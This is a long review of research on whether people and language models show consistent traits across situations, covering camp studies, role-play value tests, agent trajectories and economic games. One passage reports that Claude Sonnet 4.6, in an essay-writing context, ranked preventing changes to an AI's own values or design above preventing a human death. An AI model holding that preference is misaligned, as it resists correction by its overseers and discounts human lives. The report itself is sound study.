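The split of the variance is invented, but the pattern holds whenever situation-specific habits account for a large share of it. The average of fifty acts in one situation is almost perfectly reliable, yet it predicts an act in a new situation barely better than a single act does. Fifty acts spread across fifty situations predict it much better, but their correlation with one new act still can't exceed √0.2, or about 0.45, because the broad trait accounts for only a fifth of the variance in that act. Epstein was right that low correlations between single acts are compatible with real traits, but averaging helps much less in predicting a single act than in predicting a year of behaviour.

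Mischel and Peake repeatedly observed 63 Carleton College students for conscientious behaviour in classrooms, dormitories and the library over a semester. Other undergraduates had suggested which behaviours to watch. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations than those who considered themselves variable, but their behaviour within a given type of situation was steadier over time. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, a paper from the same debate, reports Mischel and Peake's explanation for the belief in broad traits, which is that people mistake stable behaviour for a trait. According to the paper, many studies had indeed found stability over time, but research on consistency across situations, especially in natural settings, was still insufficient.

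### Stable patterns of "if this, then that"

Both sides in this exchange treated the variation between situations as something to average away or as evidence against traits. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argue that some of the variation is itself a lasting feature of the person. Their evidence comes from a study by Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright at a residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Observers followed the children for six weeks, an average of 167 hours per child, and recorded how each child behaved in five situations: when a peer teased or threatened them, when a peer approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them or gave them a "time out" from the group.

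Earlier studies had mostly defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodwork. The camp researchers instead asked children and staff to describe individual children and noted the conditions they attached, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Two distinctions stood out: whether the encounter was pleasant, and whether it involved an adult or another child. Teasing can happen in the dining hall or at woodwork, so a finding about teasing applies in more places than a finding about woodwork.

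Most children are more aggressive when teased than when praised, so that pattern doesn't distinguish one child from another. The researchers therefore measured each child's behaviour relative to the average for each situation. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the other children when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when a peer approached in a friendly way. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the others, when a peer was friendly.

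If children differed only in their overall level of aggression, the remaining ups and downs in a child's profile would be noise and would not recur. To test this, the researchers split each child's encounters into two sets, drew up a profile from each, and correlated the two profiles. For verbal aggression, the correlation was 0.89 for Child 9 and 0.49 for Child 28. The table gives the averages for all the children.

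| Behaviour | All five situations | The three unpleasant situations only |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Physical aggression | not computed | 0.32 |

All of these differ from zero by more than chance would explain, except those for whining and prosocial talk in the unpleasant situations, and prosocial talk missed only narrowly. The variation is therefore not pure noise. The result is less useful for prediction, because an average of 0.47 leaves much of each profile unstable, and prosocial talk, the behaviour closest to cooperation, had the least stable profile across the five situations.

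When Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed the Carleton data, they found that the profiles of students who considered themselves consistent had a stability near 0.5, while the profiles of other students had almost none. They suggest that people who feel consistent are right, and that researchers had been looking for the wrong kind of consistency.

These profiles explain how behaviour can be highly predictable even when its cross-situation consistency is low. For example, four people might each follow a fixed rule. One always cooperates, one never does, one cooperates only with regular partners, and one cooperates only with strangers. The correlation between their behaviour towards regular partners and their behaviour towards strangers is zero, but anyone who has seen each person once in each situation can predict what they will do in both. Behaviour is also predictable despite a low correlation when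 a situation leads nearly everyone to act alike, as with the ten almost identical models in group B of the earlier table.

Mischel and Shoda compare the overall average to climate and the profile to weather. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would give up on forecasting particular days. Forecasting a person's behavior from a profile, however, requires someone to have observed that person in each type of situation. An observer who has seen the four people only with their regular partners can't tell the one who always cooperates from the one who exploits strangers. The stranger who knows only an agent's fifty games has the same problem.

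Researchers also have to classify situations by features that matter to the people they study. Mischel and Shoda warn that if the features are trivial to those people, any pattern the researchers find will be unstable and meaningless.

### One game under two names

*The name of the game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) compared reputation with a small change in the situation as predictors of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Stanford undergraduates and Israeli fighter pilots played the game over several rounds. The rules and payoffs were the same for everyone, but half of each group heard it called the Wall Street Game and the other half the Community Game, or Hebrew equivalents. Dormitory assistants at Stanford and flight instructors in Israel, who knew the players, had predicted who would cooperate and who would defect.

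In both groups, first-round cooperation was higher by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points or more when the game was called the Community Game, according to a 2012 blog summary of the paper. Cooperation fell in later rounds as players answered defection with defection, but it stayed higher in the Community Game. Players' reputations did not predict whether they would cooperate. The people making the predictions underestimated the effect of the name. When asked how the same player would act under the other name, they changed their estimates by only about 15 to 20 points.

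Reputation's failure to predict first moves is weaker evidence than it looks, because a first move is a single act, and the table above shows that even a good measure of a trait predicts single acts poorly. It takes about 200 players to detect a correlation of 0.2 reliably, so a smaller experiment could easily miss one. The dormitory assistants also knew the students from shared kitchens and corridors, and how students behave there may have little in common with how they play a game for money.

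The effect of the name can also be exaggerated. If about half of all players cooperate, a gap of 35 percentage points between two equally sized groups amounts to a correlation of 0.35, close to Mischel's supposed ceiling for personality. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several famous experiments on situational effects to correlations and got values of a similar size. The effects of situations and traits may therefore differ less in size than the labels "powerful" and "weak" suggest.

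The players in the experiment may still have had dispositions. A name such as "Community Game" suggests what the other player will do, so someone with a conditional disposition, such as "cooperate if the other person probably will", has good reason to act differently under the two names. Anyone interpreting a record of cooperation therefore needs to know what the game was called.

### Broad and narrow traits

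Philosophers took up this research because much of ethics, from Aristotle on, relies on virtues such as courage and honesty, and a brave person is supposed to be brave even when it is hard. In 1999 Gilbert Harman argued that there may be no character traits of the ordinary kind. Doris is more moderate. On Doris's account, saying that someone has a trait means that in situations relevant to the trait, they will behave accordingly with a probability markedly above chance. The trait is robust if this holds across a wide variety of situations, including some that discourage the behaviour, and local if it holds only in situations of one narrow kind.

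Doris uses "globalism" to mean three claims: that traits appear consistently across very different situations, that they are stable over repetitions of similar situations, and that good traits tend to come with other good traits. Doris argues that the evidence supports only the second. People have local traits that can last for years and make them differ from one another, but these traits are so narrow that a person may be reliably helpful in one situation and reliably unhelpful in another that looks almost the same. The same person can therefore have both honest and dishonest habits.

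Epstein complained that situationists, as Doris's camp is known, demand consistency in every situation. Doris's probabilistic definition avoids that charge but, as Doris admits, leaves "markedly above chance" vague. Neera Badhwar proposed a middle position, in which virtues are consistent within one area of life, such as work, without extending to another, such as marriage. That would explain how an upright official can be an unfaithful spouse. Doris accepts that such domains matter but expects to find conflicting traits even within them.

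The most serious objection is that experimenters may count behaviours as the same when the people they study would not. The philosopher John McDowell describes virtue as a sensitivity to the morally relevant features of a situation, which implies that a virtuous person should act differently when those features differ. A child may think that keeping a stray dime is fair but altering a test paper is cheating. If the child keeps the dime and leaves the test paper alone, the experimenter records inconsistent honesty even though the child has followed one rule. The objection is strong against the honesty tests because nobody established how the children saw each situation. But if any inconsistency can be explained by some private rule, no behaviour could ever count against a trait, and people would no longer know what to expect from somebody described as honest. The camp study suggests working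 out which features matter first, then checking whether behaviour follows them on new occasions.

Repeated acts in one situation are evidence of a local trait but little evidence of a robust one. Evidence for a robust trait has to come from varied situations, and Doris adds that some of them must be "diagnostic", meaning that many people would not have behaved that way. If 95% of agents cooperate in a textbook prisoner's dilemma, seeing one cooperate multiplies the odds that it is robustly cooperative by only about 1.05 (1 / 0.95). If only 20% cooperate when a partner has just cheated them and they could retaliate without losing anything, one cooperative act multiplies those odds by 5.

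Observing an agent repeatedly doesn't necessarily help if the situation reveals little about it. If the 95% are agents that cooperate every time in that game and the other 5% never do, we learn nothing from the fiftieth round that we didn't learn from the first. Doris also points out that much of the regularity in people's lives may come from the regularity of their circumstances. Someone who is calm every day at a quiet office has shown little about how they would behave in a crisis, and an agent that has handled only easy customers has shown little about how it would handle difficult ones.

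## Personality, values and working habits across contexts

Researchers can move a language model from an easy situation to a difficult one in seconds, which they could not do with the children at the summer camp. They have asked models about their values after a chat about chess, tested their personality after telling the models they had lost their jobs, and compared their habits across thousands of programming and office tasks. Scores usually change with the situation, so the test of a trait is whether the differences between models or roles persist across situations.

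### Values after a chat about chess

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, told models to play characters such as Gandalf. Each model then exchanged three messages with a second copy of itself, which played a human user. The user's opening line set the topic (grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess). The researchers then gave the character a 40-item questionnaire on ten values, asking each item in a separate copy of the conversation so earlier answers couldn't affect later ones. They tested 21 models in the roles of 60 characters from Tolkien's books and 50 real people.

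They measured stability in two ways. Rank-order stability compares characters on one value, and is high if Gandalf scores as more benevolent than Sauron after every topic. Ipsative stability compares the values within one character, and is high if Gandalf always puts benevolence above power. Both are correlations, averaged over all pairs of topics.

Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct had the highest rank-order stability, at 0.43 when playing Tolkien characters and 0.50 when playing real people. The Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families were more stable than Llama 2 and Phi. Kovač and colleagues cite human figures of 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. The comparison favours the models, since the human participants had years in which to change and the models had only a short chat, but the models were still less stable.

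Both noise and the change of topic lower these correlations. Suppose the characters' scores would correlate at only 0.6 if they had the same conversation twice. A correlation of 0.43 between topics would then be 0.43 / 0.6, or 72% of the most one could expect. The change of topic would account only for the drop from 0.6 to 0.43, and noise would account for the rest.

Rank-order stability across roles shows how consistently a model distinguishes the characters it plays. A new user deals with something closer to the default assistant. For models without an assigned role, the researchers measured ipsative stability, or how consistently each model ordered its values across topics. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct reached 0.84, Qwen-72B 0.73 and Llama-2-70b-chat 0.47. A high score can reflect an ordering that most models share. If nearly all of them put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom,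 each model's rankings will be similar across topics, but they will also be almost as similar to other models' rankings. To show that the ordering is specific to a model, a researcher would have to find that its rankings match each other more closely than they match those of other models, as Kriegmair and Wulff did with word ratings.

Longer conversations weakened the roles. Mixtral's rank-order stability for the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, while its ipsative stability hardly changed. Both results are possible because the characters drifted towards the same set of values. When Gandalf and Sauron both score about 4.6 on benevolence and 2.2 on power, each character's values stay in the same order, but noise determines which character scores as more benevolent. An operator's instruction to an agent to bargain hard might weaken in the same way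 during a long negotiation, though the result comes from one small model that is now several generations old.

Kovač and colleagues also had the characters make choices. Tolkien's characters decided how many coins to give a beggar and whether to return a bag they had found, and the real people decided how much time to set aside for religion. The highest rank-order stability was 0.31 for donations, 0.16 for returning the bag and 0.68 for religion. The difference may arise because the training text contains a lot about how religious famous people were and very little about whether a particular Tolkien character would return a lost bag.

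### Newer models playing roles

The ranking of model families did not hold for newer models. In *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, an undated follow-up by the same French research group (Flowers Team), Llama has moved from near the bottom to near the top.

| Model | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 |
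| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.81 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.28 |
| Phi-4 | 0.10 |

The scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because Flowers Team made the test harder. The new conversations are longer and more varied, and in most of them each character gets a different topic. In the original study, all the characters discussed the same topic, so if chess made them all half a point less benevolent, their order stayed the same. When Gandalf discusses chess and Sauron discusses a Reddit post, the topic can change their order. This may partly explain why Mixtral scored lower than before. Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.81 on the harder test, so low stability was a weakness of the older models, not of language models in general.

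Size seems to matter more than family, at least among the Llama and Qwen2.5-VL models in the table. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) also found that larger models within a family tended to play their roles more consistently. One exception is Qwen3-235B, which scored 0.68 on the leaderboard, below the much smaller Qwen3-32B at 0.74.

### Values while the model is doing a job

Most users ask a model to write something rather than answer a questionnaire, and its preferences show in what it writes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has better "vibes" or is more democratic. In another, they chose between 50 outcomes,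 including saved lives, sums of money, nuclear war and their own shutdown.

Changing the job had a much larger effect than changing the wording. For Llama 3.3 70B, a reworded prompt significantly moved a country's rank in 9% of comparisons, while a different job did so in 36%. A developer therefore can't assume that preferences that stay stable under paraphrasing will also stay stable when the task changes.

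The overall order of the 50 outcomes was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between jobs, but a roughly consistent order is easy to achieve when the list runs from nuclear war to gaining a dollar. The order was less stable within narrower groups. For the outcomes about human life, the average correlation was 0.88, and it fell to 0.71 for the two jobs that disagreed most. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values or design above preventing one death in a given region for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three conditions, so a safety test that used only the bare question would have missed this.

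Trhlik and colleagues also calculated how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. The exchange rates for two jobs typically differed by a factor of 1.55. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest, but this ratio is larger than the usual difference because it compares the extremes and includes any estimation error in them.

They describe Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B as the least. On the 50 outcomes, 33% of Claude's changes in rank were statistically significant, compared with 12% of Llama's. But the average change was about the same size, 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. Claude's answers probably varied less between repetitions, which makes a shift of the same size easier to detect. If so, Claude is the more predictable of the two once someone knows what job it is doing.

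A model's ranking of values can change even when the situation stays the same. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) derived rankings of moral principles from the choices of five models, then presented the same choices in reverse order. In 26 of 30 sets, the ranking changed or the choices no longer formed a consistent ranking. In one set, Grok's top principle of seven dropped to sixth. A study that changes the situation therefore has to control for order too, as Trhlik and colleagues did by presenting every pair in both orders.

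Only one of these experiments compared models with one another. Nine models wrote 2,500 texts each across the five jobs, and the researchers scored the texts for emotions and Big Five traits, then ranked the models on each. Agreement between the five rankings, measured by Kendall's W, averaged 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. For m rankings, the average correlation between two of them is

(m × W − 1) / (m − 1),

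which here gives (5 × 0.66 − 1) / 4, or about 0.58. The models therefore kept their places moderately well. But the typical difference was only 0.3 percentage points, so somebody choosing a model would gain little from knowing which one came first.

### Steady scores that have moved

*PTCBENCH* tested personality in a similar way. Models took a Big Five inventory under neutral conditions and again after a prompt put them in one of six places (a bar, a restaurant, a campus, a home, a vehicle or a workplace) or in the middle of one of six life events (the birth of a child, divorce, a new relationship, marriage, graduation or job loss). The benchmark also covers AutoGen and CAMEL, two software frameworks for building agents, both running GPT-4o-mini. The table adds these two systems to the single-assessment ICCs given earlier.

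| System | Neutral, ICC | In a situation, ICC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| CAMEL | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| AutoGen | 0.93 | 0.91 |

AutoGen has the highest reliability in the second column, and its reliability fell the least. Yet its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places, on a scale from 12 to 60. Both results can be true because each ICC compares repeated assessments under the same condition. It measures whether the system gives the same answers again in the workplace, but not whether those answers resemble the ones it gave before it was placed there. The invented scores below show how much a system's answers can change between conditions while its ICC stays high.

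| Trait | Neutral, run 1 | Neutral, run 2 | After job loss, run 1 | After job loss, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 47 | 46 | 46 | 45 |
| Conscientiousness | 48 | 49 | 30 | 31 |
| Extraversion | 40 | 41 | 31 | 32 |
| Agreeableness | 45 | 44 | 44 | 43 |
| Neuroticism | 30 | 31 | 45 | 46 |
| **ICC, one assessment** | **0.99** | | **0.99** | |

No score changes by more than a point within either condition, so the ICC is 0.99 in both. But conscientiousness drops by 18 points from one condition to the other, and the two profiles correlate at −0.36. Researchers need to compare scores between conditions to tell whether the personality stayed the same, because the reliability within each condition doesn't measure that.

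The method also favored high reliability figures. The researchers accepted an assessment only if the ICC for its averaged scores was above 0.8, and repeated it otherwise. In the second test, the prompt included the model's earlier trait scores and some of its earlier answers, which it could then try to match.

Other parts of the same prompt encouraged change by instructing the model to immerse itself fully in the situation and stating that the place and the event might influence its reactions. After the divorce prompt, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. An actor given the same instructions would probably answer similarly, so these shifts are at least partly evidence that the model can follow role-play instructions. They are weaker evidence of how an agent would behave while working for someone who happens to be getting divorced.

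The size of the shifts is also uncertain. According to the text, Gemini's openness and extraversion rose by up to 10 points in some places, but the detailed table shows changes close to zero, nearly all slightly negative. The claim that models react far more strongly than people to life events depends on these figures, so it deserves little confidence.

Assigning a personality made the scores steadier. GPT-4o-mini averaged 52.5 on extraversion when told to be highly extraverted and 20.9 when told to be the opposite. The divorce prompt lowered these scores by about 3.3 and 0.7 points respectively, compared with 10.3 points when the same model had no assigned personality. The two roles stayed nearly 30 points apart after the prompt.

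The software surrounding the model also affected the scores. In most places, GPT-4o-mini on its own scored only about 2 points lower on conscientiousness than in the neutral test. AutoGen, running the same model, scored at least as high as the bare model in the neutral test but well below it in several of the places. A personality score for GPT-4o-mini is therefore a poor guide to how an agent built on it will score.

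### Working habits in records of agents' runs

Researchers can avoid staged scenarios by studying what agents did while working. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 public benchmarks. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of one agent's attempt at a task, including its reasoning, messages, tool calls and their results. The tasks included software engineering, web browsing, office work, scientific research and customer dialogue.

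The researchers removed records that were too short, incomplete or impossible to identify, then kept only models that had worked on at least two kinds of task. They took at most 30 trajectories for each combination of model, task and harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and carries out its commands). This left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models, up to GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, in 50 harnesses.

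They described each trajectory with 318 features. Of these, 211 are based on labels that another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave to the agent's activity at each step, such as planning, reasoning or executing. These 211 record how often each activity occurred, which activities occurred together, which followed which, and at what stage. The other 107 come from a program that counts kinds of words, such as pronouns, polite phrases and negations.

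Models can look different merely because they did different work. If agents state a plan in 40% of steps in software engineering but in 20% when browsing the web, a model with mostly engineering records will seem to be a keen planner. Zhao and colleagues therefore fitted the following equation to each feature:

value = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder.

They then subtracted the task and harness effects, which they had estimated together with the model effect. Otherwise, when one model accounts for most of a harness's records, that model's habits would be mistaken for an effect of the harness. They discarded any harness that had run only one model, because its effect could not be separated from the model's.

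The adjustment treats a task or harness as shifting every model by the same amount. If one model plans carefully only when the harness encourages planning, and another always plans carefully, subtracting an average effect doesn't remove this difference. The first model's pattern is a conditional disposition of the kind Mischel and Shoda described, but it shows up as inconsistency in this analysis.

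### What passed the three filters

A feature had to pass three filters to count as a trait.

| Filter | Threshold | Features left, of 318 |
|---|---|---|
| Stability within a task | split-half reliability of at least 0.7 | 179 |
| Consistency across tasks | average correlation of at least 0.3 | 118 |
| Differences between models | ICC of at least 0.10 | 79 |

For the stability filter, the researchers randomly divided each model's runs on one kind of task into two halves and averaged each half. They correlated the two averages across all model-task combinations, then used the Spearman-Brown formula to correct for the halved number of runs. To pass, the halves had to correlate at about 0.54 or higher.

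The consistency filter tests whether differences between models carry over from one kind of task to another. For each feature, it correlates the models' averages on two kinds of task, such as office work and web browsing, then averages the correlations over all pairs of tasks that have at least four models in common. Of the 179 features that were stable within a task, 61 failed this filter. About a third of the habits that a model reliably repeats in one kind of work therefore give little or no indication of how it will compare with other models in a different kind.

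The last filter requires at least 10% of the variation between single runs, after the adjustment, to come from differences between models. Without it, a feature could pass even if the models barely differed on it.

All three thresholds are modest. An average of 30 runs can reach a reliability of 0.7 even if a single run's reliability is only about 0.07. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.3 for consistency because human behaviour rarely correlates more strongly than that across situations. But the human figure mostly describes single acts, as Epstein complained, while this filter uses averages of many runs, so a model can reach 0.3 more easily.

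When a feature only just passes, with an ICC of 0.10, 90% of its variation is among runs of the same model. The correlation between a model's long-run average and a single run is the square root of the ICC, so it is 0.32 for such a feature. The share of activity spent on planning has an ICC of 0.24 and a correlation of 0.49. The most distinctive feature is how often a model writes "we", with an ICC of 0.49 and a correlation of 0.70. These differences are useful to a company that will run an agent thousands of times, but less useful to someone with a single job for it.

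Zhao and colleagues selected the 79 features for being consistent, so the features' consistency isn't a separate finding. The number of features that passed the selection is more informative. To check it, the researchers repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different kind of task each time, and most of the same features passed each time. But any two of these analyses share most of their data. A harder test would select the features on some tasks and then check whether they still distinguished the models on the others.

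The tasks are also less varied than the number 12 suggests. Just over half of the sample, 14,296 trajectories, comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work by typing commands. Its problems fall into several of the categories, including science, security and software engineering. A habit that carries over between these categories may therefore be consistent only across command-line problems.

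### Six habits and what they measure

The 79 features tend to vary together in groups, and Zhao and colleagues used factor analysis, a method for finding such groups, to reduce them to six factors. The factors' names only loosely describe what they measure. "Responsible" measures whether a model writes as if it were working alongside the reader, and "talkative" measures whether it writes in full sentences, not how much it writes.

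| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Among the highest | Correlation with release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next step at almost every turn | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | 0.42 |
| Deliberate | Analyses each result before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | −0.24 |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | −0.36 |
| Responsible | Uses "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | −0.68 |
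| Energetic | Narrates its checks with phrases like "let me check" | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | −0.53 |
| Absolutist | Uses "not", "never", "all" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.06 |

Newer models plan more openly and are less chatty and polite. Models that planned more also succeeded at more tasks (correlation 0.38). Zhao and colleagues conclude that planning directly improves performance. They may be right, but newer models are better at most things, so the correlation can't show that planning caused the improvement.

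Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice in the list of scores, once with a date in its name and once without, which looks like an accidental retest. The two entries differ by between 0.3 and 0.7 standard deviations on each of the first five factors, which is reasonably close, but by 3.0 on "absolutist". If both entries are the same model, its "absolutist" score is weak evidence of how absolutist it is. That factor was also the least stable when the researchers left out tasks.

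The planning and deliberation scores depend on GPT-OSS-120B's labels, which matched a human's only loosely. On 56 steps that both labelled, agreement beyond chance was 0.30, where 1 is perfect, and only 0.22 for planning. GPT-OSS-120B found planning in 22 of the steps and the human in 11. Such errors can make a habit look more stable than it is. If the labeller counts every "next, I will" as planning, a model that habitually uses that phrase will score high on planning in any task, whether or not it thinks ahead.

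The six factors were almost unrelated to what the models reported about themselves. "Energetic" conduct correlated at 0.07 with self-reported extraversion, and no correlation between a factor and a Big Five trait was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The published p-value of 0.58 implies about 65 models, which puts the 95% interval for that correlation between roughly −0.18 and 0.31. A strong relationship is therefore unlikely, but one as weak as those usually found in people is just possible. Energetic conduct, such as writing "Great, I can see the file", may also not be what psychologists mean by extraversion.

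This is still the best evidence here that models differ in ways that carry over from one kind of work to another, because it comes from agents at work rather than questionnaires. But the habits that carry over are ones of style and organisation. None of the 79 features measures whether an agent reported its results honestly, kept to an agreement or took advantage of somebody's mistake. An agent that overcharged a customer would still score as planful if it announced every step, and as responsible if it also said "please" and "we" often enough.

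## Choices in economic games

Economic games give an agent a chance to take advantage of a partner, so they come closer than working habits to what the stranger wants to know. They also provide the clearest case of a model that almost always makes the same choice when a situation is repeated, but makes opposite choices in two different situations.

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 play four games inside five short stories, running each combination 300 times at a temperature of 0.8. In one story, the model headed a firm and was about to meet the head of another firm. In a second, the model and a friend were each choosing between two codes of conduct. In every story, the prisoner's dilemma gave each player 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player got 2.

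The counts for these two stories are approximate because Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, read them off Lorè and Heydari's charts.

| Model | Cooperated as a business leader, of 300 | Cooperated as a friend, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26 | 97 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 296 |
| LLaMa-2 | 10 | 274 |

The counts fit the original description of GPT-4's choices as "almost perfectly bimodal". All three models are now outdated, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

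GPT-4 would look extremely consistent if it were retested within either story. Two runs of the business story always agree, and two runs of the friends story agree 97% of the time, but one run from each story would agree only about 1% of the time. The models' ranking also changed between stories. GPT-3.5 cooperated the most of the three in the business story and the least in the friends story, and GPT-4 did the reverse, though three models are too few for a meaningful correlation.

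Every prompt labeled the options C and D. In the business story, GPT-4 always chose D in the prisoner's dilemma and always chose C in a game where cooperating has the higher payoff whatever the partner does, so a preference for one letter does not explain the choices.

A better objection is that the player has a different goal in each story. The business leader's stated goal was the largest profit for the firm, while the friend's was whatever would most benefit the friendship and fit the player's own values. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues treat the two as the same game because the points are identical, but a respondent who understood both stories would have a reason to answer them differently. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain a cooperative choice, it wrote that the friendship would matter even if it ended up with fewer points. GPT-4 may therefore have been following a sensible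 rule. The change of goal also makes its shift of 99 percentage points hard to compare with the smaller shift among people who played one game under two names.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose a robustness score, which is 1 if a model chooses the same way in both stories and 0 if its choices don't overlap. GPT-4's choices in the prisoner's dilemma give a score of about 0.05, but its published score is 0.65 because the researchers averaged over four games and, to be cautious, reduced every difference by 30%. GPT-3.5 scored 0.97, mainly because it usually defected in both stories, even in the game where defecting gains nothing.

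A model that acts the same way everywhere can be failing to respond to something important. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in all 100 rounds with a fixed partner and in all 100 with changing partners. People in an earlier study cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% with changing ones. Each condition had only one trial, but if the result holds, Qwen was very predictable and very easy to exploit.

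### Cooperation in 25 models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested far more models and games. The study covers 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and 51,906 trials, all at a temperature of 1.0 and without a system prompt. Most games lasted ten rounds. The prompt included the number of rounds and the full history so far. Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters, such as J and F, and changed the letters at random between trials.

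Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These are averages over ten games in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three games in which players contribute to a common pot. The models were much more alike in coordination games, where players mostly gain by matching each other's choices, with scores from 0.62 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cooperation scores are therefore much more informative than coordination scores for someone choosing a model.

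It is less clear whether a cooperative model is also generous in other games. Affonso reports that bargaining demands were unrelated to cooperation, because models demanded between 32% and 51% of the total whatever their cooperation rate. That evidence comes from games between models, which only the 16 mostly cheaper models played. None of those cooperated more than 56.8% of the time, so the results don't cover how the most cooperative models bargain. But Affonso also reports that OpenAI's newest models offered less and demanded more than Anthropic's, which suggests some connection.

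The developers' averages for cooperation and trust correlate at only about 0.1, although Affonso describes the two as following parallel patterns and GPT-5 Nano comes last on both. The correlation is low because of Llama 3.3 70B, the only model from Meta, which cooperated 19.9% of the time but trusted its partners more than any other developer's models did on average. Without it, the correlation is about 0.8. One model changes the result too much to tell from these data whether cooperation and trust belong to one trait.

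The estimates for the nine strongest models are also rough. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, runs from 63.8% to 79.3%, which includes the averages of the next three Claude models. The nine models played each combination of game and opponent only once, so these data don't measure how consistently a model plays the same game against the same opponent. They faced only fixed strategies, such as always defecting, whereas the other 16 models also played one another.

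Affonso registered a test with changed cover stories but did not run it at scale. This is the most serious gap, given that GPT-4's behavior reversed between business and friendship settings. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time in abstract games with lettered options, but it is unknown whether it would do so in a dispute over an invoice.

### From one version to the next

Affonso reports that cooperation fell across successive generations of OpenAI's models and rose across Google's. This pattern is less clear among models of similar size.

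| Series | Cooperation, from older to newer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI, nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |

The trends hold for the small OpenAI models and for Google's Flash series. But GPT-5.4 regained most of the cooperation that GPT-5.3 had lost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than its predecessor, so extrapolating from earlier versions would not have predicted either model's cooperation rate.

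Affonso's headline figure, a 33-fold decline in cooperation, compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which is a smaller kind of model. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, cooperation fell to about an eighth of its earlier level, and defection rose from 49.7% to 93.7%, slightly less than double. Affonso's warning that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often therefore can't be correct. The change is still drastic for a company that has built its purchasing around a fairly cooperative agent.

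The developer's name doesn't predict cooperation well either. Affonso calls it the dominant predictor, and it does account for about 40% of the variance among the 25 models' rates. But randomly dividing the models into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Most of the remainder comes from Anthropic's four larger models, which all cooperated about 70% of the time, while its two smaller ones cooperated about 40% of the time.

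### The last round

In a game of known length, nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so a player who cares only about points should defect then. If both players expect that, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People don't defect throughout, although Affonso notes that their cooperation typically falls to between 10% and 20% in the last round. The models differed sharply from one another in how they played.

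| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
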